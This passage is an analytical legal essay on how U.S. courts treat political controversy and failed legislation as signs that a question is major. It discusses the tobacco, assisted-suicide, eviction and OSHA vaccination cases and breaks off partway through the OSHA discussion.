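# Political controversy and failed legislation as evidence that a question is major

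## What makes a question major, and the tobacco case of 2000

The major questions doctrine is a rule that United States courts use when they read statutes. It requires the executive branch to have clear authorization from Congress, not just broad or vague words, before it exercises a power of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first used the name in 2022, though judges had by then applied the idea to cigarettes, assisted suicide, evictions and vaccines. Courts must first decide whether the power in dispute is important enough to trigger the doctrine. Legal scholars call that property majorness, and no statute defines it. Judges infer it from evidence, including two kinds that come from politics rather than from the statute or the economy: a heated national debate over the policy, and a record of bills that would have authorized the policy but that Congress did not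 pass.

### Delegation and the clear-statement rule

Congress cannot write every rule itself, so it passes statutes that set a goal, give an agency powers and leave the details to the agency. Lawyers call this delegation, and the statutes often use very broad language. In 1934 Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to regulate radio in the "public interest". In 1938 it put the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in charge of drugs, and defined a drug to include any article other than food "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Broad statutes stay in force after the problems their drafters had in mind are gone. Eventually an agency applies one to something the drafters never discussed, someone who dislikes the result sues, and a court has to decide whether Congress granted that power.

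A court ordinarily reads a statute's words in context and asks what they most naturally mean. Between 1984 and 2024, under a precedent called *Chevron*, courts also accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if that reading was reasonable, on the theory that Congress had left the agency to resolve the ambiguity.

Under a clear-statement rule, by contrast, judges will not read a text to have a certain effect unless it says so plainly. Courts have long presumed, for instance, that a new law does not penalize past conduct or expose a state to lawsuits unless Congress unmistakably said so. The major questions doctrine, in its current form, is a clear-statement rule. In *West Virginia et al. v. Environmental Protection Agency et al.* (2022), the Supreme Court required "something more than a merely plausible textual basis" before it would accept an agency's claim to a power of this size.

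Nicotine acts on the brain, and smokers want it to, so a literal reader would probably conclude that the 1938 definition of a drug covers it. A judge applying *Chevron* would have asked only whether the FDA's reading was reasonable. Under the doctrine of 2022, the judge first asks whether power over cigarettes is major and, if it is, looks for words that grant that power in particular. The phrase "any function of the body" is too general. Deacon and Litman (2023) warn in *The New Major Questions Doctrine* that even broad and otherwise unambiguous statutes may now fail this test. They point out that in 2000 judges still weighed a policy's importance alongside ordinary meaning and the rest of the statute.

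The doctrine takes its name from Stephen Breyer's (1986) article *Judicial Review of Questions of Law and Policy*, though Breyer had something milder in mind. Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, asked why a court should defer to an agency about the law, and gave two answers. The agency may know the field better, or Congress may have wanted courts to defer. Congress rarely says whether it wanted this, so judges have to imagine what a reasonable legislator would have wanted. Breyer listed practical facts that help: whether the agency has special expertise, whether the statute's wording is loose enough to invite interpretation, whether the agency can be trusted to take a balanced view, and how important the question is. Congress, Breyer wrote, is more likely to have "focused upon, and answered, major questions" and to have left the small gaps to daily administration.

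In that scheme, a major question was a reason for the judge to interpret the statute independently, and the agency could still win. Under the 2022 doctrine, the agency loses unless it can point to clear words in the statute. *Chevron* was two years old when the article appeared, and according to *The Jurisprudence of "Degree and Difference"*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, Breyer wrote to keep it from becoming a "single, simple rule" of deference. Other accounts trace the doctrine to different cases. Griffith and Proctor (2022), in *Deference, Delegation, and Divination*, begin with a 1994 case in which the Court refused to let the Federal Communications Commission free long-distance telephone carriers from filing their rates, because the agency had only the power to "modify" requirements. Justice Neil Gorsuch, in a 2022 concurring opinion, went back to an 1897 dispute over railroad prices.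 But Breyer wrote the sentence about major questions that the Supreme Court quoted in the tobacco case.

### The signs of majorness

Judges have no official checklist, and Gorsuch allowed that the list may be open-ended. The opinions of 2022 and the cases that Deacon and Litman survey contain these signs:

- The policy would govern a significant portion of the American economy or make private parties spend billions of dollars.
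- The agency has never before used the statute to do anything similar.
- The agency relies on vague words or on a minor provision that Congress wrote to fill a gap.
- The policy would turn the statute's scheme of regulation into a different kind of scheme.
- The policy calls for expertise that the agency does not have.
- The policy intrudes on a field that state law usually governs.
- The agency's legal theory would also support other policies, more drastic than the one before the court.
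- The public, the states or members of Congress are in open political controversy over the policy.
- Congress has considered bills to authorize something like the policy and has not passed them.

Griffith and Proctor sort such signs by what they measure. Some measure a question's weight in the country at large, others its weight inside the statute, where a small provision should not carry a large change. Political controversy and rejected bills are of the first sort, and they have a peculiarity that the size of an industry lacks. They record what people did in politics, often decades after Congress passed the statute that the court is reading. (A rejected bill, here, is any bill that would have granted or confirmed the disputed power and did not become law, whether or not anyone voted it down.)

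"Controversy" also has several meanings. It can mean a moral disagreement that more facts would not resolve, such as whether a doctor may help a patient to die. It can mean wide public attention. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.*, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2000) noted that the FDA received over 700,000 comments on its tobacco proposal, more than it had ever received on any subject. Or it can mean division between the parties, as when one administration issued a climate rule for power plants in 2015, the next repealed it in 2019, and the one after that began writing a new rule. A policy can be controversial in one of these ways and not in the others. A tax form that confuses everyone draws attention without dividing the parties, and a moral dispute can divide the members of each party among themselves.

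### The FDA's claim over cigarettes

In August 1996 the FDA issued a rule to keep cigarettes and smokeless tobacco away from minors. The agency had never before claimed authority over tobacco sold without promises of a health benefit, which is how companies ordinarily sell it. It argued that nicotine affects the body, since it causes addiction, stimulates, calms and controls weight. It also argued that manufacturers intend those effects, because everyone knows of them, customers buy cigarettes to get them, and the companies' own research and statements showed that they designed cigarettes to deliver active doses. The FDA concluded that nicotine was a drug and the cigarette was a device for delivering it.

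The rule was modest compared with the theory behind it. Adults could still buy tobacco, but retailers could not sell to anyone under 18 and had to check photo identification for buyers under 27. The rule also banned free samples, packs of fewer than 20 cigarettes, and outdoor advertisements within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, and it limited most print advertising to black text on a white background. The FDA focused on young people because 82% of adult smokers had tried their first cigarette before turning 18, and it reasoned that people who have not started by then seldom do.

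Tobacco manufacturers, retailers and advertisers sued. A district court held that the FDA had authority over tobacco, though not over its advertising and promotion. An appeals court reversed, and in March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the FDA by five votes to four.

O'Connor, writing for the majority, began with an argument that did not depend on politics. Under the 1938 Act, a product that the FDA regulates must be safe for its intended use. The FDA had found that tobacco was unsafe and killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. If the Act applied, the agency would have to take cigarettes off the market, but Congress had repeatedly passed laws on the assumption that they would stay there. The FDA replied that a ban would do more harm than good, because addicted smokers would suffer withdrawal or turn to a black market. O'Connor answered that the test was whether the product was safe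 for the person using it, and that the merits of a ban were a separate question. She concluded that tobacco did not fit the Act.

### Sixty years of bills, laws and denials

Her next argument was historical, and it is why the case matters for rejected bills. It drew on three parallel records.

| Period | What officials said about the FDA's power | Bills to grant the power that failed | What Congress enacted |
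|---|---|---|---|
| 1914–1929 | The FDA's predecessor disclaimed authority unless sellers made therapeutic claims | A 1929 Senate bill to extend the 1906 drug law to tobacco | Nothing on tobacco and health |
| 1963–1965 | The FDA disclaimed authority in a 1963 letter and in testimony in 1965 | Three bills in 1963 and one in January 1965 | A warning on every cigarette pack (1965) |
| 1969–1976 | The FDA's commissioner testified in 1972 that only Congress could label or ban cigarettes | None cited | A ban on broadcast advertising (1969 Act); removal of tobacco from the consumer product safety agency's powers (1976) |
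| 1977–1986 | The FDA turned down petitions to regulate cigarettes in 1977 and 1980; a health department official disclaimed authority in 1983 | None cited | Reports on addiction (1983), new warnings (1984), rules for smokeless tobacco (1986) |
| 1987–1992 | The commissioner testified in 1988 that regulation under the Act did not look possible | One bill in 1987 and two in 1989 | Grants to states that forbid sales to minors (1992) |

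O'Connor held that Congress had ratified, or adopted as its own, the FDA's view that the 1938 Act gave the agency no power over cigarettes. Every time Congress legislated on smoking, its members had heard this view from the FDA, and they then passed laws that took it for granted. The rejected bills helped to prove that Congress knew what it was doing. When Representative Udall proposed in 1963 to amend the Act "so as to make that Act applicable to smoking products", he presumably thought that it did not yet apply. The cabinet secretary responsible for health thought the same, and in 1964 urged Congress not to make the change, because it might outlaw cigarettes completely and the public would not accept that after Prohibition.

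The failure of Udall's bill would prove little by itself. A bill can fail because Congress runs out of time, because members object to some detail, or because they think it unnecessary, and O'Connor reported only that the proposals of the 1960s did not become law. The enacted statutes rule out some of these explanations. Udall introduced his bill again in January 1965. Five months later Congress passed the labeling law, which required one mild warning on each pack and barred anyone from requiring another health statement there. Congress had therefore found time for the subject, and it passed a weaker measure while Udall's stronger bill was before it.

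The weaker option, the labeling law, also had legal force, unlike a failed bill. Both chambers passed it and the President signed it, so a court had to reconcile it with the 1938 Act. This was a problem for the FDA because drug regulation works largely through the directions and warnings on labels, and Congress had barred any agency from requiring further health warnings on cigarette packs. The events of 1976 are stronger evidence for the same conclusion. A district court had held that the Consumer Product Safety Commission could regulate cigarettes under a law on hazardous substances, but Congress took that power away before the commission could act. This episode counts for as much as many bills that never left committee, because Congress affirmatively decided the question of agency power over tobacco.

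O'Connor rested her conclusion on the statutes and wrote, "We do not rely on Congress' failure to act." But she returned to the rejected bills in the last part of the opinion, where she quoted Breyer's 1986 sentence and explained why the nature of the question made this "hardly an ordinary case". The FDA was claiming authority over an industry that made up a significant portion of the economy. By its own account, it could ban cigarettes outright if it found no reasonable assurance of their safety. Tobacco also had its own political history, in which Congress had created a separate regulatory scheme for it and had "squarely rejected proposals to give the FDA jurisdiction". O'Connor concluded that Congress could not have meant to delegate a decision of such "economic and political significance" in "so cryptic a fashion".

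One can reconcile the two passages. In the first, O'Connor was interpreting the 1938 Act in light of later laws, and the bills were only background. In the second, she was asking whether a court should presume any delegation at all on such a question, and it may be enough there that Congress had kept returning to the subject. The distinction is not clean, however, because she ended the second passage by deferring to Congress's "consistent judgment" to deny the FDA this power. The failed bills seem to be part of that judgment, and so to have mattered more to her reasoning than she admitted.

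Popular controversy mattered much less to the Court's reasoning. O'Connor mentioned the 700,000 comments in her account of the facts but drew no inference from them. She also did not rely on a moral dispute or a party split. Her reference to "political significance" was mostly about Congress's own record on tobacco.

### The dissent, and the law of 2009

Justice Breyer wrote the dissent for the four justices on the losing side. He argued first that cigarettes fell within the Act's literal definition of a drug-delivery device and that regulating them served the Act's purpose of protecting health. The majority denied neither point. Breyer also rejected the claim that the FDA would have to ban cigarettes if it regulated them. He gave the example of a popular, mildly addictive sleeping pill that turned out to be dangerous, but whose users would switch to something worse on the black market if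 it were suddenly banned. He thought it would be perverse for the law to force the agency to choose the deadlier remedy.

Congress had rejected bills to give the FDA authority over tobacco while the agency denied having it. After the FDA announced its plans in 1995, members introduced bills that year and again in 1997 to strip it of any such authority, and those failed too. Breyer concluded in his dissent that the rejected bills showed only that neither side could find the votes, and that their defeat "proves nothing". He also drew the opposite lesson from the episode of 1976. Congress had moved fast against other agencies that tried to regulate tobacco, yet more than three years after the FDA did so, it had enacted nothing in response.

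Breyer's argument about the failed bills is hard to answer, and O'Connor's disclaimer partly concedes it. It does not answer the Court's reliance on enacted laws, where Breyer had to argue more narrowly. He pointed out that the labeling law barred only extra health statements on cigarette packs. The Court had read it that way in 1992, and nobody accused the FDA of breaking it. He also cited a 1997 statute on the FDA, passed while the lawsuit was under way, which provided that nothing in it should affect the question whether the agency had authority over tobacco. According to Breyer, this was the only time Congress had expressly addressed that question, and it had left the question open. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that Congress had settled the matter long before.

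Breyer and O'Connor also read the FDA's earlier denials of jurisdiction differently. Breyer considered them conditional. The agency had said that it lacked proof that manufacturers intended nicotine's effects, and in the early 1990s it obtained that proof in company documents, including one that described the cigarette pack as "a storage container for a day's supply of nicotine". O'Connor pointed to officials who had attached no such condition. The commissioner in 1972 had called the regulation of cigarettes "the domain of Congress", and the health department's witness in 1983 had testified that Congress reserved the issue to itself. The record that both justices quote includes both kinds of denial, but O'Connor has the stronger argument for 1972 and 1983, when much of the legislation was taking shape.

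Breyer's last point was about controversy, and his conclusion was the opposite of the one the later doctrine would draw. On his view controversy is a safeguard, because it makes the administration answer for what its agency does. He allowed that courts might presume, in close cases, that decisions with enormous social consequences belong to elected legislators. But Presidents face elections too, he argued, and voters would notice a decision so "important, conspicuous, and controversial." O'Connor replied that an agency's power must rest on a valid grant from Congress, however controversial the issue and however accountable the executive. That is true, and Breyer would not have disputed it. They disagreed about whether the words of the 1938 Act were such a grant, which accountability to voters cannot settle.

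Congress settled the practical question nine years later with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which explicitly gave the FDA authority to regulate tobacco products, as the International Legal Consortium's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes. The Senate passed it by 79 votes to 17, and the House agreed to the final text by 307 to 97. Members had been proposing to put tobacco under the federal drug laws since 1929, so the failures O'Connor cited reflected the votes available in those years. The Act also avoided the problem in her first argument, since Congress wrote separate provisions for tobacco instead of leaving the FDA to treat cigarettes as a medical device that had to be safe.

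## Assisted suicide: Gonzales v. Oregon (2006)

In the tobacco case, the Court considered Congress's record on tobacco but did not draw on the public debate over it. Six years later, in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006), the U.S. Supreme Court did include a public debate in its legal reasoning, though only in one sentence. The U.S. Attorney General had claimed that a federal drug law let him stop doctors from helping terminally ill patients to die, even where state law allowed it.

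### Oregon's law and the federal drug law

In November 1994, Oregon voters approved the Death with Dignity Act by 51% to 49% (Ludwig, 2006, *Authority with the Force of Law*), making Oregon the first state to legalize physician-assisted suicide. The Act survived a lawsuit and took effect in October 1997. Opponents put a repeal on the ballot that year and lost by 60% to 40%.

The Act covers Oregon residents whom doctors expect to die of an illness within six months. The patient must ask in writing before two witnesses, and a second doctor must confirm the diagnosis and that the request is voluntary. The patient's doctor may then prescribe a lethal dose but may not administer it. Between 1998 and 2004, 208 people ended their lives this way, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physician-Assisted Suicide and the Controlled Substances Act* (2006).

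The drugs that Oregon doctors prescribed for this purpose fall under the Controlled Substances Act, which Congress passed in 1970 to fight drug abuse and trafficking. The Act does not mention assisted suicide. Doctors need a federal registration to prescribe the drugs it covers. Under a 1971 regulation, every prescription must serve "a legitimate medical purpose", and since 1984 the Attorney General has been able to revoke a registration that is "inconsistent with the public interest". Before doing so, he must consider five factors, including the advice of the state licensing board and any threat to public health and safety.

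### Reno's opinion and the failed bills

In July 1997 Senator Orrin Hatch and Representative Henry Hyde wrote to the Drug Enforcement Administration. They argued that hastening a death is not legitimate medicine and invited the agency to act against Oregon doctors who did it. The agency's head agreed, but Attorney General Janet Reno (1998) overruled him the following June in *Statement of Attorney General Reno on Oregon's Death with Dignity Act*.

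Reno reasoned from the purpose of the drug law because Congress had not defined its key terms. Congress had wanted to stop trafficking and drug abuse, and she found no evidence that it meant to displace the states as the main regulators of medicine. Her narrow conclusion protected doctors who followed Oregon's procedures, but the government could still pursue a doctor who assisted a suicide in a state that had not authorized the practice. She also disclaimed a power the administration might have wanted. President Clinton opposed assisted suicide and had signed a law in 1997 against spending federal money on it, so it is hard to read her opinion as a policy preference presented as law.

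Hyde introduced a bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 4006* (1998), on the day of Reno's announcement. It would have let the Attorney General revoke the registration of any doctor who intentionally supplied a controlled drug to cause or assist a suicide. The bill made an exception for pain relief, even where the drug increased the risk of death. Relias Media's *Hyde-Nickles bill defeated in Congress* reports that a coalition of 52 health care organizations still fought it. Many of the specialists who objected had long opposed assisted suicide, but they expected doctors who feared an investigation to undertreat pain. Hyde withdrew the bill before the House could vote. In the Senate, Don Nickles tried to attach it to a large spending bill, but gave up when Ron Wyden of Oregon threatened to block the whole package with a filibuster.

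The second attempt, the Pain Relief Promotion Act of 1999, came much closer to passing. It combined support for palliative care with a ban on giving state assisted-suicide laws any weight in decisions about a doctor's registration. Baptist Press reported that the House passed it 271 to 156, with 200 Republicans and 71 Democrats in favor. Senate leaders said they had the votes too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes to Ban Doctor-Assisted Suicide*, but Wyden again threatened a filibuster. In October 2000 the House approved the measure again as part of a tax bill, but the measure never passed the Senate. KFF Health News' *House Approves Pain Relief Act as Tax Bill Attachment* described the tax bill as facing both a filibuster and a possible veto.

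The failure of these bills can hardly be called a considered decision by Congress to withhold the power. One chamber passed the 1999 bill by a wide margin, and the other never voted on it. The sponsors presented their bills as clarifications and did not concede that the power was missing. The House Judiciary Committee's report, which the Congressional Digest's *Overview of the Federal Response* (1998) reprints in part, described Oregon's law as contrary to the "already existing" drug law. A clause in the 1998 bill would also have barred anyone from inferring from the bill's passage whether assisted suicide already violated the Act.

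Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, mentioned the failed bills only in his account of the facts, where he noted that Congress had not passed legislation granting "the explicit authority Attorney General Reno found lacking". He did not use them in his legal analysis. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2006), lists later congressional action as a factor in both the tobacco case and this one. That is right if "action" means enacted law, because Kennedy did rely on a 1978 statute in which Congress left the definition of ethical medical practice to the Secretary of Health and Human Services.

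### Ashcroft's rule

John Ashcroft, who as a senator had supported efforts to curb assisted suicide, became Attorney General in 2001. In February, Oregon's attorney general wrote to ask for a meeting if the Justice Department planned to reopen the question. One of Ashcroft's advisers replied in April that he knew of no pending legislation that would prompt a review, and that the department would gladly include Oregon's views in any review. In November, Ashcroft issued a rule that reversed Reno's position without consulting Oregon.

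Under the rule, assisting suicide was not a legitimate medical purpose, and prescribing controlled drugs for it violated the Act regardless of state law. A doctor who prescribed them for this purpose could lose the right to prescribe and also risked prosecution, since supplying these drugs without a valid prescription is a federal crime.

Oregon sued, together with a physician, a pharmacist and several terminally ill patients. A district court blocked the rule, and in 2004 an appeals court held it invalid because Congress had not clearly authorized the federal government to intrude on the states' regulation of medicine, and because the Act's language was aimed at ordinary drug abuse. In January 2006 the Supreme Court affirmed, six to three. Alberto Gonzales had by then succeeded Ashcroft, so the case bears his name.

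### Where the phrase came from

Kennedy took the words "earnest and profound debate" from *Washington v. Glucksberg* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1997). Washington State had made the opposite choice to Oregon's by making it a crime to help another person attempt suicide. Doctors and dying patients argued that this violated the Fourteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deprive people of liberty without due process of law, but the Court upheld the ban.

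In Washington v. Glucksberg (1997), the Court reasoned partly that a new constitutional right takes a subject largely "outside the arena of public debate and legislative action". States were already debating and legislating on assisted suicide. Voters in Washington and California had rejected proposals to legalize it, Oregon's voters had approved one, many bills had failed in other states, and Iowa and Rhode Island had just adopted explicit bans. The majority concluded that Americans were engaged in an earnest and profound debate about the practice, and that its decision "permits this debate to continue, as it should in a democratic society." Justice O'Connor, writing separately, saw no reason to doubt that the democratic process would strike a proper balance, and would leave the first attempts to the "laboratory" of the states.

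In Washington v. Glucksberg (1997), the debate was therefore a reason for judges to hold back and had no bearing on what any statute meant. In 2006 Kennedy used it against the Attorney General, who might also have cut the debate short. Both rulings left state law in place, first Washington's ban on assisted suicide and then Oregon's law permitting it.

Even so, the Court was now using the phrase as evidence of how much power Congress had given the Attorney General in 1970 and 1984, well before Oregon's vote. Congress in 1970 could not have been reacting to the ballot measures of the 1990s. The inference therefore works only as a general presumption that Congress does not delegate questions of this kind in passing, regardless of when the controversy begins.

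### What the debate did in the opinion

Kennedy quoted the phrase on the first page of his opinion. He wrote that the dispute was partly a product of a political and moral debate, but that resolving it required interpreting a statute, a familiar task for courts.

Kennedy began with the text of the Act, which authorized the Attorney General to make rules only on the "registration" and "control" of drugs and for carrying out his own functions. The Act defines "control" as adding a drug to one of its five schedules, and Ashcroft's rule added nothing to any schedule. The rule did not fit the registration power either, because Ashcroft had not considered the five factors and had declared a whole category of conduct criminal. Kennedy thought it would be anomalous for Congress to limit so carefully the Attorney General's power to deregister one doctor, but give him, by implication, a power to criminalize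 what any doctor did.

Kennedy next considered the structure of the Act and the expertise of the people who administer it. Congress had given the medical judgments to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. If the Secretary concludes on medical grounds that a drug should not be scheduled, the Attorney General cannot schedule it. Kennedy inferred that Congress was unwilling to leave such judgments to an official without medical training.

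The U.S. Supreme Court returned to the debate over assisted suicide only after calling the idea of an implicit delegation "not sustainable". It said that the importance of the issue, a subject of earnest and profound debate across the country, made the "oblique form" of the claimed delegation "all the more suspect".

In this sentence, Kennedy treats the debate as evidence that the issue is important, and the importance as a reason to distrust a grant of power that Congress made only indirectly. His phrase "all the more" presupposes that the delegation was already suspect. He did not write that a debated question requires clear authorization. Later in the opinion, when he turned to the states' traditional authority over medicine, he found it "unnecessary even to consider" clear-statement requirements, because the text and the background principles of federalism were enough.

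The outcome would very probably have been the same without the debate. Suppose Ashcroft had banned something uncontroversial that Oregon permitted, such as prescribing a particular painkiller for a minor ailment. He would still have added no drug to a schedule, skipped the five factors, relied on a medical judgment and overridden a state's regulation of its doctors. Kennedy explicitly objected to that wider power, saying that the government's theory would let the Attorney General decide "whether any particular drug may be used for any particular purpose". Reno had also reached the same result in 1998 without treating the debate as a reason.

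Kennedy contrasted the drug law with the communications law, which lets an agency make whatever rules it needs to carry out the law's provisions. If Congress had written the drug law that way, the Court would ordinarily have deferred to any reasonable interpretation, and Kennedy conceded that the government's understanding of medicine was, on its own, "at least reasonable". The only remaining grounds for rejecting the rule would then have been the debate and the states' role, and his opinion does not establish that the debate alone would have been enough.

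The Harvard comment calls Kennedy's reading of the text strained. It argues that if the Attorney General has no power to define a valid prescription, it is unclear what authorized the 1971 regulation, which everyone accepted. It concludes that the real motive was worry about excessive delegation, and it interprets the sentence about the debate as a concern for "major questions". The comment's criticism of the textual argument is fair, but the worries it goes on to describe are mostly about other things, namely that an official acted alone, outside his expertise, and in an area that belongs to the states.

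*Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), decided the previous year, supports the same conclusion. The Court held that the federal government could apply its drug law to people who grew or used marijuana for medical purposes, although California allowed it. California, like Oregon, had departed from federal policy on a disputed medical practice, but that did not protect its residents. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in the Oregon case, accused the majority of a "hasty retreat" from *Raich*. The statute better explains the different outcomes. Congress itself had placed marijuana on the schedule for drugs with no accepted medical use, while the drugs that Oregon's doctors prescribed were on a schedule for drugs that have one. The comparison is imperfect, because *Raich* was mainly about what the Constitution allows Congress to do.

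### The dissent that Roberts joined

Justice Antonin Scalia wrote the main dissent, which Thomas and Chief Justice John Roberts joined. Scalia thought the government should win on any of three grounds. First, courts owed deference to the Attorney General's reading of his department's own regulation. Second, even without deference, that reading was the most natural one, since medicine means preventing, curing or relieving disease, and the American Medical Association considered assisted suicide incompatible with the physician's role as healer. Third, even without the regulation, Congress had left it to the Attorney General to decide what the "public interest" required when he registered doctors.

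Scalia answered Kennedy's point about expertise by agreeing that the question was moral. He wrote that the legitimacy of assisted suicide depends on "a naked value judgment", so the health secretary's training was irrelevant. This is a good reply to Kennedy, but it creates a difficulty for Scalia's own side. If expertise can't settle the question, the usual reason for leaving it to an executive official disappears, and the case for leaving it to elected legislators gets stronger. Scalia responded that Congress had already decided. In his view, the word "legitimate" set a national standard, and the only question was what Congress had done in the Act, not what it should do.

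He also denied that the rule relied on a large power hidden in a small provision. The Justice Department had already used the drug law against doctors over weight-loss treatment, anabolic steroids and aggressive pain management, none of which was ordinary drug dealing. He argued that the tobacco case did not help Oregon, because Congress had legislated repeatedly on the subject in that case. He said that requiring a clear statement merely because a state had permitted what federal law forbade would be "a novel and massive expansion" of clear-statement rules.

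Scalia gave the national debate no weight. He cited the 47 states that condemned assisted suicide as proof that the accepted meaning of medicine had not changed. *Glucksberg* had itself reported that voters and legislators were mostly reaffirming their bans, so an earnest debate can continue even when nearly every state takes the same side. The intensity of a debate is therefore a poor measure of how evenly people are divided.

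Roberts, then in his first term, dissented without writing separately. Sixteen years later he quoted "earnest and profound debate" in his opinion for the Court in *West Virginia v. EPA*, and he did so again in the student debt case of 2023. A judge may rely on a precedent he voted against without formally contradicting himself. But in 2006 Roberts was willing to find power over assisted suicide in the words "public interest" despite that debate.

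### A moral debate in the states

The controversy in *Gonzales* was mainly a moral disagreement. It was also partly partisan, since Republicans supplied most of the votes for the 1999 bill and the Justice Department changed its position after a Republican administration replaced a Democratic one. But the disagreement did not strictly follow party lines. A Democratic President opposed assisted suicide while his Attorney General did not act against Oregon, the Democrat Joseph Lieberman introduced the 1999 Senate bill with Nickles, and hospice groups that disliked Oregon's law worked against the bills. People also disagreed about who should decide whether to allow the practice. In Oregon, even opponents of assisted suicide resented the House vote as federal interference, according to California Healthline's *‘PAIN RELIEF’ ACT*.

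Under the second argument, a state-by-state debate is legally relevant in a way that a fight between parties in Congress is not. States were already regulating medicine in 1970, and Congress relied on this when it wrote the drug law, for instance by tying a doctor's federal registration to a state license. A court can reasonably infer that Congress did not expect the Attorney General to take over regulating medicine. A later dispute between the parties does not support a similar inference about an old statute, because it shows what politicians want now.

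When the Court struck down Ashcroft's rule, the question returned to the states, which were already deciding it. Oregon could keep its law, other states could keep their bans, and voters in either could change their minds without having to persuade Congress. By contrast, when a policy needs a national agency to carry it out, a ruling against the agency sends the policy's supporters to Congress, where opponents can block it just by preventing a vote.

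Congress can still legislate on assisted suicide. Kennedy accepted that the federal government can set national standards for health and safety, and *Glucksberg* counted the 1997 federal funding law among the results of the debate. If the Senate had passed the 1999 bill and the President had signed it, Congress would have overridden Oregon's choice by ordinary democratic means. The majority objected to a "single executive officer" overriding that choice on the basis of general language about prescriptions.

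## Evictions and vaccines: the pandemic cases (2021–2022)

During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used decades-old laws in ways nobody had tried before. Between August 2021 and January 2022, the Supreme Court ended a national ban on evictions, blocked a vaccination rule for large employers and allowed another for health workers. All three disputes reached the Court as emergency applications, in which the justices decide only whether a policy may operate while the lawsuits over it continue.

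The Court also had more recent evidence about Congress than it had in the tobacco case. Congress had passed its own eviction ban and let it expire, and the Senate voted against the employer rule five weeks before the Court blocked it.

### The eviction ban

In March 2020 Congress banned evictions for 120 days from properties that took part in federal assistance programs or had federally backed loans. The ban expired in July and Congress did not renew it. In September the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imposed its own ban, which covered all residential property nationwide and carried criminal penalties. Congress extended the CDC's order by one month that December, and the CDC then extended it three more times, through July 2021.

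The CDC relied on the Public Health Service Act of 1944, which authorizes regulations that officials judge "necessary to prevent the introduction, transmission, or spread of communicable diseases" from one state to another. To carry out these regulations, officials may provide for inspection, fumigation, disinfection, pest extermination, the destruction of infected animals or articles, "and other measures". The CDC reasoned that some evicted tenants would move to another state and take the virus with them. Earlier regulations had mostly quarantined sick people or banned animals that carry disease, such as small turtles, which can spread salmonella.

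Realtor associations and property managers in Alabama and Georgia sued. A district court ruled for them in May 2021 but left the ban in force during the appeal, and in June the Supreme Court voted five to four not to intervene. Kavanaugh (2021), in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*, agreed with the plaintiffs that the CDC had exceeded its authority. He voted to leave the ban in place because it would expire in a few weeks and the extra time would help the government distribute rental aid. The ban expired on July 31. Three days later the CDC imposed a new one, limited to counties with substantial or high transmission, which by late August included more than 90% of all counties.

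The Supreme Court ended the ban on August 26 in *Alabama Assn. of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Servs.* (2021), an unsigned opinion from which three justices dissented. The majority read the list of measures in the 1944 Act as limiting the general power that came before it. It reasoned that fumigation and pest control attack a disease directly, while an eviction ban affects its spread only if some evicted tenants would move while infected. The majority added that even if the text were ambiguous, Congress must speak clearly when it grants powers of vast economic and political significance.

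The Supreme Court considered this power significant because between 6 and 17 million tenants were at risk of eviction and Congress had provided nearly $50 billion in rental assistance, which the Court took as a rough measure of the ban's cost. The ban also intruded on landlord-tenant law, which belongs mainly to the states. The CDC's theory had no obvious limit, and the majority asked whether the same reasoning would let the agency order free grocery deliveries to the sick or free high-speed internet for people working from home. The majority did not mention public disagreement about evictions.

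Deacon and Litman date the remaking of the major questions doctrine to this opinion, partly because it gives one paragraph to interpreting the text and several to the policy's importance. But the majority rejected the CDC's reading before it mentioned importance, an order of argument that resembles Kennedy's in the assisted suicide case.

### What a lapsed law can show

The majority mentioned Congress's conduct twice in the eviction opinion. In its account of the facts, it wrote that the CDC "decided to do what Congress had not". Near the end, it added that Congress had been "on notice" that a further extension would almost surely need new legislation, and had failed to act in the weeks before the ban expired. The majority used this second point, fairly, to explain why the government should get no more time while landlords waited for relief. It did not use Congress's failure to act to interpret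 the 1944 Act.

A lapsed law is better evidence than a rejected bill in one respect, because both chambers passed it and the President signed it. The eviction ban of March 2020 shows that Congress was then willing to go as far as 120 days for housing with a federal connection. Its expiry shows much less, because Congress had set the end date at the start of the pandemic and no vote was needed for the ban to lapse. Members may have thought 120 days was enough, or wanted a longer ban but failed to agree on the rest of a relief package. Once the CDC had acted, they may have thought another law unnecessary.

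Justice Breyer, dissenting, also relied on an enacted law. When Congress extended the CDC's order in December 2020, it described the order as issued under the relevant section of the 1944 Act. Breyer concluded that Congress "did not bristle" at the government's reading. His argument resembles O'Connor's in the tobacco case, that Congress had ratified the FDA's view of its own powers. The majority mentioned the extension but did not answer Breyer's point.

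The extension isn't conclusive either. Congress may have been granting a power that it thought the CDC lacked, and one month in a large relief act is weak support for an order that ran, with renewals, until the following summer. Breyer's argument from the 1944 Act itself was stronger. The Act undisputedly allows quarantines, which arguably restrict people more than a limit on evictions does. He also found a newspaper report that a health department had forbidden landlords to remove sick tenants without its permission during the influenza outbreak of 1920, so legislators in 1944 could have known of such a measure.

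### Vaccinate or test

In September 2021 President Biden announced that large employers would have to require vaccination against COVID-19. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued the rule on November 5. Employers with at least 100 employees had to require vaccination or let unvaccinated employees wear masks and take a weekly test instead. People who worked only at home or outdoors were exempt. The rule covered about 84.2 million employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Stays OSHA Vaccination and Testing Standard* (2022).

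OSHA relied on its 1970 founding statute, which lets it issue emergency standards without the usual public consultation. To do so, the agency must determine that employees face "grave danger" from a new hazard or from a toxic or physically harmful substance or agent, and that an emergency standard is needed to protect them. OSHA had used this power ten times in fifty years, but never to require vaccination.

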